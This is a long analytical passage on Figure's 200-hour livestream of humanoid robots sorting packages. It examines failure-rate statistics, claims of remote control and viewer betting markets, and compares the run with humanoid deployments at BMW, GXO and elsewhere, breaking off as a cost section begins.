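Figure was in a much better position to measure accuracy. A scanner under the belt could have checked every package automatically, and with 249,560 packages, the margin of error around an error rate of 1% would have been 0.04 percentage points. Timm and Virani both assumed there was a scanner somewhere along the conveyor, but Figure hasn't said whether it had a working one.

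Such a precise rate would still apply only to the packages on the loop. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for claims about objects a robot hasn't handled before, the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of trials. If the loop held 500 different packages, the margin around a 1% error rate for new packages would be about 0.9 percentage points. Even that margin would hold only if the 500 resembled the packages a customer receives.

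### What a run without failure proves

A run with no failures can give a lower bound on the mean time between failures, the shortest mean time still reasonably compatible with the result. It can't give an ordinary estimate, because that would require dividing 200 hours by zero.

The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so that a failure is equally likely in every hour of operation. If the mean time between failures is M hours, the probability of getting through T hours without one is e^(−T/M), where e is about 2.718. A short M makes a long clean run very unlikely. The 95% lower bound is the value of M at which the probability of a clean run falls to 5%:

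e^(−T/M) = 0.05, so T/M = ln 20 ≈ 3, and M ≈ T/3

| Hours without a failure | 95% lower bound on the mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 | 8 hours |
| 200 | 67 hours |
| 1,000 | 334 hours |
| 3,000 | about 1,000 hours |

Meeting Figure's original eight-hour target would have proved very little. A team that failed every three hours on average would still complete an eight-hour shift without a failure about 7% of the time. The 200-hour run is much stronger evidence, since it makes a mean time between failures below 67 hours implausible.

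The true mean time between failures may be far higher. A team with a mean of 289 hours would have an even chance of completing 200 hours without a failure, and one with a mean of 2,000 hours would have about a 90% chance. The run can't distinguish between them. A customer running a belt all year would see about 130 failures at a mean of 67 hours but only four or five at 2,000.

Proving a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days on one belt. A system with a true mean of exactly 1,000 hours would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and it would need a mean of about 4,300 hours for an even chance. If the company allowed one failure, it would need to run for about 4,700 hours to prove the same 1,000-hour mean. It could also finish the 3,000-hour test in under two weeks by running ten belts for 300 hours each, provided the failure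 rate is constant.

Perfect scores from a few trials mislead in the same way in other robot tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. The survey's convention is slightly stricter, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at the lower end instead of 5%, and would put the bound for the livestream at 54 hours.

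### How far to trust the 67 hours

Assuming a constant failure rate treats each of the 200 hours as a separate test, but the hours shared the same belt, building, software and staff. *Physical AI* warns that continuous operation and a shared setup can make robot trials correlated. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, recommends that researchers either treat a continuous run as one observation or account for the dependence between jobs, because each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind.

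By that standard, Figure has one success in one attempt, which rules out only a success rate below 5% for 200-hour runs of this kind. This agrees with the 67-hour figure, since a team with that mean time between failures would finish one such run in 20. Three clean 200-hour runs, with different robots and on different belts, would raise the lower bound on the success rate from 5% to about 37%.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states formally that, to judge a policy across a range of environments, researchers have to draw their test environments at random from that range. Figure instead chose one belt at its own headquarters. A parcel centre with dust, temperature swings and unfamiliar packages might cause failures that never occur at headquarters, and nobody can calculate from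 the livestream how often those failures would happen.

**Several robots shared the work**, with replacements at hand, so each one may have been much less reliable than the 67-hour run suggests. If each robot broke down every 40 hours on average and another took over within a minute, the team would have had about five breakdowns during the run but still no failure by Figure's definition.

If Figure replaced Frank or other robots because of faults, the bound for a single working robot would be lower, as the table shows.

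| Robot faults in 200 hours | 95% lower bound on the mean time between faults |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67 hours |
| 1 | 42 hours |
| 2 | 32 hours |
| 5 | 19 hours |

Polymarket's traders may have seen the counter stop once for two minutes. If it did, and that counts as a failure, the same numbers give a bound of 42 hours for the team.

Wear is a more serious problem for the calculation, because it makes the failure rate rise with age. In rich countries, roughly one 30-year-old in a thousand dies each year. If that rate stayed constant with age, people would live for about a thousand years on average. The robots in the livestream worked for only about 40 to 67 hours each on average, so a tendon, bearing or fingertip that usually lasts 500 hours would probably have survived. Running ten belts in parallel would not reveal such a weakness either, because the same robots would have to work for much longer.

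Figure didn't count automatic resets as failures. This is reasonable if the robot recovers without help, because the customer loses only a few seconds. But Figure didn't publish the number of resets. If the robots reset once an hour, for example, a person supervising them would see the policy get stuck about 200 times during the run.

The distinction depends on nobody helping the robots. If someone off camera nudged packages down the chute, as Pain suspected, some of those moments might have become failures without the nudge. A log of every time a person touched the belt, the packages or a robot would show whether this happened. Figure's package counter doesn't, because it goes up the same way after a nudge as after an unaided recovery.

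**Figure announced the run in advance, which makes the result considerably more credible.** Suppose a team of robots fails every eight hours on average. It would have only a 1 in 20 chance of running for 24 hours without a failure, but a company that filmed 20 attempts in private would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run to publish. Figure couldn't choose among recordings this way because Adcock had already promised a livestream. It may well have rehearsed, but rehearsals don't make a lucky run more likely during the livestream.

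Figure's repeated extensions of the run don't matter either. A team of robots with a mean time between failures of 67 hours has a 5% chance of running for 200 hours without a failure, whether the company plans for 200 hours or decides each morning to continue. The extensions would bias the result only if Figure could tell that a failure was coming, for instance from an overheating joint, and end the stream first. There is no report of this, but it is possible because Figure chose to stop at 200 hours.

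The announcement set the starting time but left Figure free to decide what counted as a failure. Polymarket's rule, which was public before hour 109, seems to have led to a different verdict on the same run.

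## The audience and the suspicion of remote control

### How many people watched

The Polymarket traders were a small part of the audience. Humanoid Guide reported that the stream had more than 1.5 million views on X in its first eight hours and over 3 million by the 24-hour mark. TechRadar reported 10 million on X for the original video. Its article describes the 24-hour attempt as a plan, so it probably appeared before the lower count had reached 3 million, and the two counts can't measure the same thing. Most likely the lower one counts plays of the video and the higher one counts impressions, the number of times X displayed the post. Figure also streamed on YouTube, so the total audience was larger than the one on X.

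The Star wrote that the stream drew "millions of viewers", but the counts support only millions of views. Someone who looked in five times may count as five views, and scrolling past the stream may count as an impression.

Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that a launch post by the Chinese company Unitree had 14.7 million impressions on X in October 2026, and that one by 1X for its NEO robot had 69 million. If the 10 million were impressions, the livestream was popular for a robot video but not exceptional. It was unusual mainly for its length.

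Viewers named the first three robots Bob, Frank and Gary, and Figure then added visible name tags, according to Fox News. The robots otherwise look alike, so the tags helped anyone following the rotation tell them apart. Timm, for instance, could report that Rose had replaced Frank.

The names also made it easy to think of each robot as a worker with a shift. The Financial News wrote that Gary worked for about eight hours before Frank took over, twice the battery cycle Adcock described. The newspaper concluded that the video had "effectively proved" that the robot can work like a human. Many of the comments it collected were half-joking fears about jobs, such as "Guys, we're cooked."

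### Bets on the counter

Polymarket users bet far more on the package count than on reliability. After 30 hours, the market *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?* had drawn $17,684 in trading. A few days before the end, *# of Packages Pushed by Figure's F.03 Robots by May 21* (2026) had drawn $148,186, and traders gave the robots a 27% chance of reaching 250,000 packages. Struct's page for the 250,000 mark later listed $236,000 in trading by 392 people.

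The robots stopped 440 packages short of that mark, which they would have reached in another 21 minutes at their average pace. The deadline for the bet was 10 p.m. Eastern time on 21 May, about 201 hours after the stream began, and Figure ended the run roughly an hour before then. Its choice of stopping time therefore seems to have decided the bet. There is no report that anyone with inside knowledge traded on it, but people who knew the plan would have had a large advantage over those who could only watch the counter.

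One of the bets can also be used to check the robots' speed. Polymarket's *# of Packages Pushed by Figure's F.03 Robot in 8 Hours?* settled at between 10,250 and 10,500 packages, an average of 2.74 to 2.81 seconds each. This agrees with the press report of 10,000 packages after seven hours and 44 minutes.

Another bet may help explain why the price of a 200-hour run fell suddenly on 18 May. Polymarket's *Will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure Through May 21* counted only failures that happened after it was created. Such a bet makes most sense if traders already considered the earlier one lost, which would fit the counter having stopped for two minutes. But only 68 people traded on the new bet, and someone may simply have wanted a yes-or-no question.

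The rules describe the robots as "fully autonomous", but a hidden operator who kept the counter rising would not have changed the payout of any of these bets. The traders had a financial reason to look for pauses but not for an operator, so their bets are not evidence that the robots were autonomous.

### Why a human shape misleads

A person who can dance can almost certainly also climb stairs and carry a box. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University and co-founder of Agility Robotics, thinks viewers make the same assumption about robots that look like people. "People automatically extrapolate," he said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, published in June 2026. A robot arm that performs a dance move may seem merely "cool", but when a humanoid performs the same move, viewers assume it has a dancer's other abilities.

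A robot can have one such ability without the others, because engineers may have trained it for that one alone. In the same article, Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of a robot that pours a glass of wine but may be unable to do so with a different bottle or glass, or in another room. Levine considers pouring under these varied conditions harder than a backflip in a single stage demonstration.

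A person who can turn over a package every three seconds at a sorting belt can also pick one up from the floor, free a jammed chute or notice a leaking bag. Viewers who see a humanoid robot turn over packages at that speed may assume it can do these other tasks too, although the stream showed none of them. They would probably assume less about an industrial arm with a suction cup, even if it placed just as many packages.

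Hurst added that many startups exploit this habit to raise money. He has a commercial interest, since Agility competes with Figure, but Agility also builds a humanoid, so he isn't arguing against the shape. His point about viewers also fits how the press wrote about Gary.

The habit may also explain some of the suspicion. People know why someone raises a hand to their head, so they look for a human reason when a robot makes the same movement. An industrial arm swinging upwards between two packages would not have made anyone think of a headset.

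### The raised hand

During the first shift, a robot seemed to touch its head, and some viewers took this as a sign that someone wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. In a common form of teleoperation, the headset shows the operator the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot's arms copy the operator's arm movements. If the operator reached up to adjust the headset without pausing the connection, the robot would reach for its own head.

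A Tesla event in Miami in December 2025 had already raised suspicions of remote control. One of the company's Optimus humanoids was handing out water when it knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Electrek (2025) wrote that an operator had apparently taken off a headset while still connected to the robot. Fortune (2025) reported this theory as speculation, said the cause was unknown, and noted that Tesla had not immediately responded to its questions.

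The resemblance between the two cases is limited. In Miami, Tesla's robot made a grasping motion with both hands and then collapsed, as it might if nobody was controlling it any longer. Figure's robot raised a hand and kept sorting. That would fit an operator adjusting a headset better than one taking it off, but the gesture could also have many explanations unrelated to headsets. Whatever happened in Miami is evidence only about Tesla's robot.

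Adcock's explanation, on Bloomberg Television on 15 May, was that the robot sometimes moves its left hand up and out of the way when it turns left to take packages. He said viewers would see this "every single time the robot turns for packages", and that there was "absolutely no teleoperation".

"Sometimes" and "every single time" aren't quite consistent, but anyone with the recording could easily test the explanation by listing the left turns in an hour of video and checking how often the hand rises and whether it follows the same path. A person adjusts a headset only now and then, so a movement that accompanies nearly every turn is a habit. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

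The gesture is weak evidence for either side. A high count would explain it without proving that the robot was autonomous, since an operator might also learn to lift an arm out of the way at every turn. A low count would weaken Adcock's explanation more than his claim of autonomy, because the policy learned from recordings of teleoperators and may have copied their odd movements. If an operator had touched their headset during the demonstrations, the robot might occasionally reach for its head with nobody controlling it.

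### Could operators have done the work?

Figure could have staffed a remotely controlled livestream without much difficulty. Two hundred hours is 25 eight-hour shifts, and the company already employs teleoperators to record training data. The robots' speed is a better argument against remote control. In early 2025, Figure's policy took about five seconds per package, and with Sport Mode it could work faster than the teleoperators who had taught it. Those teleoperators presumably needed more than five seconds per package, whereas the robots in the livestream averaged 2.89.

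Better equipment and the Figure 03's faster joints could have narrowed this gap. But Aimé Gérard, sorting by hand, averaged about 2.55 seconds per package, excluding breaks, and finished ten hours with a sore left forearm. Teleoperators working through a robot would have had to come within about 13% of his pace, day and night, for more than a week. The 2025 results, like most of the evidence, come from Figure, but the company published them more than a year before the dispute, so it had no reason to adjust them for it.

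The robots' mistakes also look more like a trained network's than a remote operator's. Pain saw a robot reach too short and then repeat the same grasp. A person might misjudge the distance through a headset once or twice, but would then probably reach further.

These arguments make it very unlikely that people steered the robots for the whole run, but they are much weaker evidence against a person taking over only when a robot got stuck. If an operator had stepped in for 30 seconds every hour, that would have added up to 100 minutes, or 0.8% of the run. The average pace would have barely changed, and most viewers would have missed the interventions.

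Occasional help of this kind would still matter to a customer, because somebody would have to be on call around the clock. The main evidence that no such help was given is Adcock's denial, which covered any remote human involvement, not just continuous steering.

### How much Adcock's word is worth

Figure had a strong reason to want viewers to believe its robots were autonomous, because its valuation rests largely on the promise of robots that work without people. TechRadar's reporter was therefore too generous in doubting the headset theory partly because Figure "has no reason to lie". But the company also had good reason to fear being caught in a lie. A secret crew of operators would have needed dozens of shifts, and any of them could have talked.

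Figure's record gave sceptics some grounds for distrust. Fortune (2025) had questioned whether Adcock's statements about the company's work at BMW matched what its robots did there. Outsiders also had few chances to see the robots in person. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* describes a technology conference to which Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics brought robots but Figure did not. Adcock told the interviewer he considered such events "a giant waste of time".

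Figure, however, is more explicit about autonomy than most of its competitors. Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher in computer science at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that viewers should doubt any robot video unless the company or a research paper explicitly calls it completely autonomous. In an October 2026 review of ten videos from robot makers, Token Runner found such a statement for only three, all from Figure. Another was partly labelled, one remained unchecked, and the five with no label came from Unitree, UBTECH and Boston Dynamics.

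An explicit statement makes a company easier to hold to account, because a false one would be a lie rather than an omission. But as Token Runner points out, a label is only the maker's claim about what the robot did. Adcock had made similar statements before. Earlier in 2026, Elon Musk asked about another Figure video, "Autonomously or remotely operated?", and Adcock answered "Fully autonomous", according to Webull, a brokerage.

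Viewers can reasonably suspect remote control in an unlabelled video, because companies still use it in public. In October 2026 the carmaker Faraday Future showed an $89,000 humanoid to visitors in Brooklyn Bridge Park in New York. International Business Times UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) reported that people controlled the robot remotely while developers collected data for later uses.

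### What video can settle

A single unmistakable slip on video might be enough to show that a person was controlling the robots, but 200 hours without one would not rule out a careful hidden operator. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot demonstrates 8-hour warehouse shift*, which summarises an Indian news report, notes that viewers searched the footage for signs of remote control. It adds that the report did not establish how closely people supervised the robots or whether anyone intervened off camera.

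The recording could still provide better evidence than gestures, for example if someone plotted the package counter minute by minute. Human operators tire, take breaks and differ in speed, so if a team of them were controlling the robots, the sorting rate would probably vary in a pattern that repeated with their shifts. The daily averages are very steady, but they could hide changes from one hour to the next.

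Reaction times would be more revealing. A person usually needs about a fifth of a second, or six frames of video at 30 frames per second, to respond to something unexpected, and a remote connection adds more delay. If the robot's hand regularly changed direction within two or three frames of a package slipping, a person could not have been steering the hand.

Slow reactions would be weak evidence of remote control, since the policy carries out short sequences of movements before it checks the sensors again. Even fast reactions would not rule out an operator who chose the packages while software controlled the grip. Neither method would reliably detect an operator who took over for half a minute once an hour.

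### Tests that would settle it

The simplest convincing test would be to disconnect a robot from the network. Figure says Helix-02 runs entirely on board, so the robot should sort just as well offline. On one battery charge, it could work for about four hours and place nearly 5,000 packages without handing over to another robot or exchanging messages with the others. Someone from outside the company would have to confirm that every radio was off, or set up the belt in a room that blocks radio signals.

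A successful test would directly prove autonomy only for those four hours. But if the robot worked at its usual pace without help, Figure would have had little apparent reason to use operators in May.

Network logs from the livestream would be more direct evidence about the run. A robot that only reports its condition mostly sends data, while a robot under remote control also has to receive a steady stream of commands. Brief takeovers would appear as bursts of incoming data. The logs would need to cover the local wireless network, because an operator in the same building would not need the internet. Figure could edit its own logs, so a recording made by an outsider at the time would have been much stronger evidence.

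An inspector at the belt could check whether someone off camera was nudging packages, as Pain suspected. Such help could benefit even a robot disconnected from the network, and no network log would record it. An inspector who could walk around the building and arrive unannounced at night could look for anyone nudging packages as well as for remote operators.

As of early December 2026, Figure does not appear to have published network logs or let an outsider inspect the system, and there is no known admission or retraction. A parcel company that puts a robot on its own belt can check for remote control itself by controlling the network, watching the floor and recording every time a person has to help.

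## Humanoids at customers' sites and other long runs

Figure had put robots to work for a customer before the livestream. In 2025 its previous model, the Figure 02, loaded sheet metal at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. That work took about six times as many hours as the livestream, and BMW has confirmed the main totals. Agility Robotics, a rival from Oregon, has a longer record with its humanoid, Digit, which moves plastic storage boxes called totes.

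### Figure 02 at BMW

In the plant's body shop, workers take metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a fixture, a frame that holds the parts while industrial robots weld them together. The Figure 02 did this loading. It had about two seconds to place a part within 5 millimetres of the right position, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. The parts are rigid and the fixture never changes, so the job is more predictable than handling packages, but the robot must place the parts much more precisely.

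Figure and BMW both report that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, and helped produce more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, while BMW says ten. The companies may have counted from different starting points, since the robots spent time on tests before they joined the production line.

The robot contributed little to each car. It loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or three pieces of sheet metal per car.

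The 1,250 hours also fill only about half of the 11 months. At ten hours a shift, they amount to 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. Figure mentions "six months of daily runtime". The 11 months therefore seem to cover the whole period at the plant, including months when the robot wasn't yet working full shifts.

### Targets without results

Figure set targets for speed, accuracy and human help at BMW. It published the targets but not how well the robot met them.

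| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Full cycle | 84 seconds | none |
| Loading the three parts | 37 seconds | none |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | over 99% per shift | none |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | 0 per shift | none |

The totals, 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours, work out to roughly 150 seconds per cycle, well above the target of 84. At the target speed, 30,000 cycles would have taken 700 hours.

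The other 550 hours may include practice outside production and time when the line stopped or had no car ready, so this doesn't prove that the robot was too slow. But slow cycles and recoveries from mistakes would have the same effect on the average, and we can't tell from the totals which of these causes were responsible.

The accuracy target was to place all three parts correctly in 99% of cycles, which allowed the robot to misplace only about one part in 300. The best barcode success rate that Figure reported for the same model in 2025 was 94.4%, or about one error in 18 packages. Accuracy matters more in a car plant, where a badly placed part can spoil a weld or stop the line, than in package sorting, where a person can turn over a badly placed package.

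Figure probably knows how often people had to help, because it wrote that "every intervention logged" had shaped its later designs. The wording also implies that the robot missed its target of zero interventions on at least some shifts.

Publishing that number would be useful even if it were well above zero, because a long record with a few known problems can be as informative about reliability as a shorter run without any. Suppose people had stepped in 11 times over the 1,250 hours. The method used earlier for the livestream would then give a 95% lower bound of about 69 hours on the average time between interventions. The livestream's bound was 67 hours with no failures.

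Figure was more open about hardware. It reported "minimal hardware failures" but named the forearm as the part that failed most often. The forearm has to hold the parts for three directions of movement in a small space, where heat is also a problem. A circuit board there passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the Figure 03, Figure removed this board and the moving cables and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the computer.

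The livestream was too short to show whether the new wrist lasts longer. That would take a deployment about as long as the one at BMW.

### The dispute over the "fleet"

In early 2025, Adcock described the BMW work as more advanced than it was. In February he wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for its first commercial customer. BMW spokesperson Steve Wilson told Fortune that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at any given time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours.

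The robot began working during live production in March. Around the end of the month, Adcock posted a video of it loading parts and wrote, "This isn't a test". The video showed another Figure robot standing idle beside it. BMW would not say whether the second robot was there to take over from the first.

Adcock could defend the word "fleet" if several robots took turns, since the three robots in the livestream also shared one job. He would find it much harder to defend "end-to-end operations" as a description of one robot practising a single loading task after hours. BMW declined to comment on the discrepancy and referred Fortune to Adcock. Neither he nor Figure's representatives had answered the magazine's questions by the time it published the article in April 2025.

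BMW later confirmed totals of 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts, which show that Figure went on to do substantial production work. Fortune's suggestion that the robot workforce might be "as much hype as reality" therefore fits the spring of 2025 better than the end of that year. But the totals don't make the February statement true, and BMW's final account still describes a robot doing one job.

### What the Figure 03 has done for customers

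BMW invited Figure back with the Figure 03, this time for a logistics job called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A small train or transport robot then takes the trolley to the line, according to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*.

Sequencing at BMW is harder than the livestream task because the robot has to choose the right part as well as grasp it accurately, then put it in the correct slot. In the livestream, the robot handled every package the same way, wherever it was going. At BMW, the robot also has to pull a heavy wheeled cart, which requires its legs and arms to work together.

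Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the "first demonstration" of the Figure 03 performing a logistics workflow at the BMW plant, but gives no hours, speed or error rate. BMW said development was continuing in parallel at the plant and at Figure, which suggests the job was not yet routine. Humanoid Guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for parts sequencing in US* notes that BMW's announcement also left out the number of robots and their level of autonomy.

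Catalyst Brands, which owns JCPenney and other American clothing retailers, planned to use Figure's robots for a job closer to package sorting. On 26 May 2026, five days after the livestream ended, it announced a partnership with Figure that would start at its distribution centre in Reno, Nevada. According to Catalyst Brands (2026), the robots would first help workers with a pouch sorting system. In such systems, items usually travel in hanging bags, which someone has to load. If the robots do the loading, the work resembles induction in a parcel centre, but with clothing and other goods instead of labelled packages.

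Adcock said in the announcement that Figure's humanoids could start work across different industries "instantly". But according to the same announcement, the two companies would still have to identify the best uses for the robots. Figure's experience at BMW is also evidence against "instantly", since the Figure 02 went through months of testing before it worked full shifts.

The deal is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected company, because Figure says the investment firm Brookfield has stakes in both Figure and Catalyst. Catalyst may still have chosen the robots on their merits, but Brookfield benefits if Figure gains a customer.

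As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a result from Reno. The Figure 03 therefore has a warehouse customer but no public record of how well it does the work. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) credits the older Figure 02 with a "first logistics deployment" but doesn't name the customer or say how long the robots worked there.

### Digit at GXO, Schaeffler and Amazon

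Digit's best-known workplace is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, which the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx. Mobile robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinates each transfer. GXO began with a trial in late 2023 and signed a multi-year commercial agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

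In November 2025, Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* announced the total for this site. If the count began with the commercial agreement, as New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* indicates, Digit averaged about 270 totes per weekday, or one every 107 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Figure's robots placed 100,000 packages in about 80 hours.

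The slow average is weak evidence of how fast Digit can move, because the number of totes depends on how many orders the warehouse has and how many hours the robots work, and neither can be worked out from Agility's total. The average does show that a robot may add much less to a real warehouse's output than its top speed suggests.

Digit has worked eight-hour daily shifts since early 2025 at the automotive supplier Schaeffler's factory in Cheraw, South Carolina, according to the market tracker New Market Pitch. Over 15 months of weekdays, these shifts would total about 2,600 hours, or 13 times the length of the livestream. The tracker counts Cheraw and Flowery Branch as the only two sites with publicly verified, intensive use.

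Agility's own figure is higher. In a September 2026 filing for its stock market listing, the company reported nine customer sites and more than 65,000 operating hours, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Another article in The Robot Report refers to "commitments across nine customer facilities", which could include places where Digit has barely started work. The filing also reports 2025 sales of $1.8 million, which suggests that paid work was still on a small scale.

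The 65,000 hours cover both commercial work and trial programmes. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) notes that the total is not specific to GXO. New Market Pitch estimates that about 75 Digits were in use in mid-2026, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. Dividing the hours by 75 gives nearly 870 per robot, long enough to expose parts that wear out after a few hundred hours. Some of the hours probably came from robots that Agility has since retired, so the true average may be lower.

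Amazon's record with Digit is less encouraging. Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and tested the robot with empty totes. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was still an active customer, an Agility spokesperson said the companies had "completed multiple pilots" and that Agility looked forward to working with Amazon again after launching its next robot. So Amazon seems to have stopped using the current one. The spokesperson stressed that the next model would be safe to work alongside people, and Amazon may have been waiting for that.

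### "We did that two years ago"

At an event in San Francisco, someone asked Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst about Figure's livestream. He replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." Humanoid Guide explains that he was referring to Digit's work for customers including Amazon, Schaeffler and GXO.

The dates only partly support him. By May 2026, GXO's commercial agreement was almost two years old and Amazon's tests were older, but Digit had worked daily shifts at Schaeffler for just over a year.

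The bigger problem is the word "that", because the robots did different jobs.

| | Figure 03 in the livestream | Digit at GXO |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | mixed bags, envelopes and boxes | plastic totes |
| Main difficulty | finding the label and turning the package over | lifting and carrying a load without losing balance |
| Place | a test belt at Figure's headquarters | a customer's working warehouse |
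| Known record by May 2026 | 200 hours without a reported failure | over 100,000 totes since 2024 |
| Who depended on the result | nobody outside Figure | GXO and its client |

A tote is rigid, easy to recognise and shaped for lifting. Digit doesn't have to find a label on it or turn it over. Robotics & Automation News (2025) lists Digit's tasks as moving totes on and off mobile robots, loading conveyors and stacking containers. None of these requires the finger control needed to handle a crumpled mailing bag.

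In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news reported that Hurst saw data from Digits in the field as a route to more varied handling in the future, including picking individual items and assembling kits. Agility had therefore not done Figure's task two years earlier, and Digit may still be unable to do it.

Digit's work is harder in other ways. It can lift up to 35 pounds (16 kg), while most of the packages in the livestream looked light enough for one hand. A dropped tote can also interrupt a customer's orders, whereas a package that fell off Figure's loop delayed nobody. Hurst's remark is fair if "that" means keeping a humanoid at work for months in a real business, but it is wrong as a comparison of dexterity or unbroken running time.

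### Barriers and other preparations

Customers have so far usually kept people and humanoid robots apart, although the robots' makers argue that they can work in places designed for people. Agility says its Digits have worked inside safeguarded cells, which protect employees from a moving or falling robot. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the Figure 02 and improved the factory's 5G coverage.

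A barrier reduces the risk of injury but makes small problems take longer to fix. If a tote falls inside the cell, somebody usually has to stop the robot, go in to pick it up and restart the work. The same would apply to packages on the floor beside a sorting belt, so a parcel centre would need to count these interruptions as well as the dropped packages.

Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that Digit had passed an outside safety inspection at an online retailer's warehouse, a field inspection recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. This is evidence only about that installation and doesn't show that Digit can work safely among people elsewhere. Agility describes working safely among people as an aim for its next model.

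BMW and GXO also chose sites that were already heavily automated. BMW picked its body shop partly because the staff there were used to new machines, and transport robots already brought most of the material to the line. At Flowery Branch, mobile robots deliver the totes. A humanoid's work is more regular at these sites because other machines bring the objects to roughly the same place each time. The sites are therefore a poor test of how the robot would cope in an older building where people push the carts.

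BMW starts with a theoretical assessment of a new robot, then tests it on real BMW tasks at the manufacturer's laboratory. If that goes well, BMW tries the robot in a plant before starting a full pilot. Figure's livestream is most like the laboratory tests, except that no customer had set the task or the pass mark.

Good laboratory results may still transfer quickly to a customer's site. BMW said the move from the laboratory to the plant went faster than it had expected, and that movements trained in the laboratory soon worked in stable shifts. Robots from the Chinese company Robot Era initially sorted packages about 30% more slowly in real centres. The objects may explain the difference, since a laboratory can obtain the exact parts for a BMW X3 but not the parcels that a centre will receive in the future.

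### Other long runs by learned policies

Other companies had already tested learned policies for many hours, though on robot arms rather than humanoids. In 2025 the California company Dyna Robotics reported that its system had folded napkins for 24 hours with a success rate above 99%. The same year, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reported that a robot had made espresso for 13 hours.

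Figure's run was more than eight times as long as Dyna's and 15 times as long as Physical Intelligence's. It also included handovers between walking robots, which fixed arms on mains power don't need. But making an espresso involves a longer chain of different actions than turning over a package, and a mistake early in the chain can spoil the drink.

A success rate is the most useful thing missing from Figure's livestream. Dyna reported one, and X Square Robot gave one for its one-hour parcel run. Neither number came from an outside test, but a customer can use either to estimate how many items a person would have to correct.

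The companies organised all of these runs themselves, as demonstrations. Customers can confirm some of the numbers from deployments, as BMW and GXO have done. Agility reported its 65,000 hours in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and false statements to investors can have legal consequences. None of this is an independent count of errors.

### What companies leave out of deployment records

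A customer's decision after a trial is evidence that a demonstration can't provide, because the customer has seen how the robots perform on bad days as well as good ones. GXO plans to add Digits at two more sites in early 2027, more than three years after its first trial. This suggests that GXO found the robots useful enough to continue, although it was apparently in no hurry to expand.

BMW's decision is harder to interpret. It brought Figure back, but for a different job in a different hall, and neither company has said that the Figure 03 will take over the sheet-metal loading. This may mean that the Figure 02 wasn't clearly better at the loading than a worker or a fixed machine. But BMW may have intended the job as a trial from the start, and Figure was retiring the Figure 02 anyway.

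In September 2026, Figure announced that it had destroyed most of its Figure 02s, including some that it had jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland for a film. Figure said it wanted to protect its designs. The maintenance records may survive, but outsiders can no longer learn much from the robots themselves because independent engineers can't inspect the worn joints.

Companies most often omit the number of robots behind a total. Moving 100,000 totes would be much more impressive for one Digit than for ten. GXO and Agility have not disclosed how many robots they plan for the new sites, what GXO will pay or how much it expects to save, according to EconoTimes. Companies also tend to publish a robot's hours of operation without its downtime during planned shifts. A robot that worked 1,250 hours might have been available for 99% of its planned shifts or for 60%.

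Customers evidently ask for such numbers in private. GXO plans to introduce another humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo, if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports that the two companies must first meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. In tests of kitting, where a worker gathers a set of items, Apollo reached 96% of the human benchmark. The report doesn't give the number of incorrect kits or how often someone helped.

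GXO has more experience with humanoids in warehouses than almost any other company, and its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has told investors that the robots have not yet produced a clear return. By then, Digit had moved totes for GXO's client long enough to show that it could do the job, but the company paying for it still did not know whether it cost less than a person or a simpler machine.

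## Cost and the case for fixed machines

A parcel centre considering Figure's robots would have even less cost data than GXO had with Digit. Segreto's *How to Value a Technology That Does Not Exist Yet* gives the most detailed public estimate for the livestream task, at about 0.4 cents per package for the robots and 2.2 cents for human workers. The estimate combines a measured speed with several guesses, and with more cautious guesses the robots cost more than human workers.

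### The cost of one package

The model adds up what a station costs in a year, divides by the packages it handles, and adds the cost of correcting mistakes:

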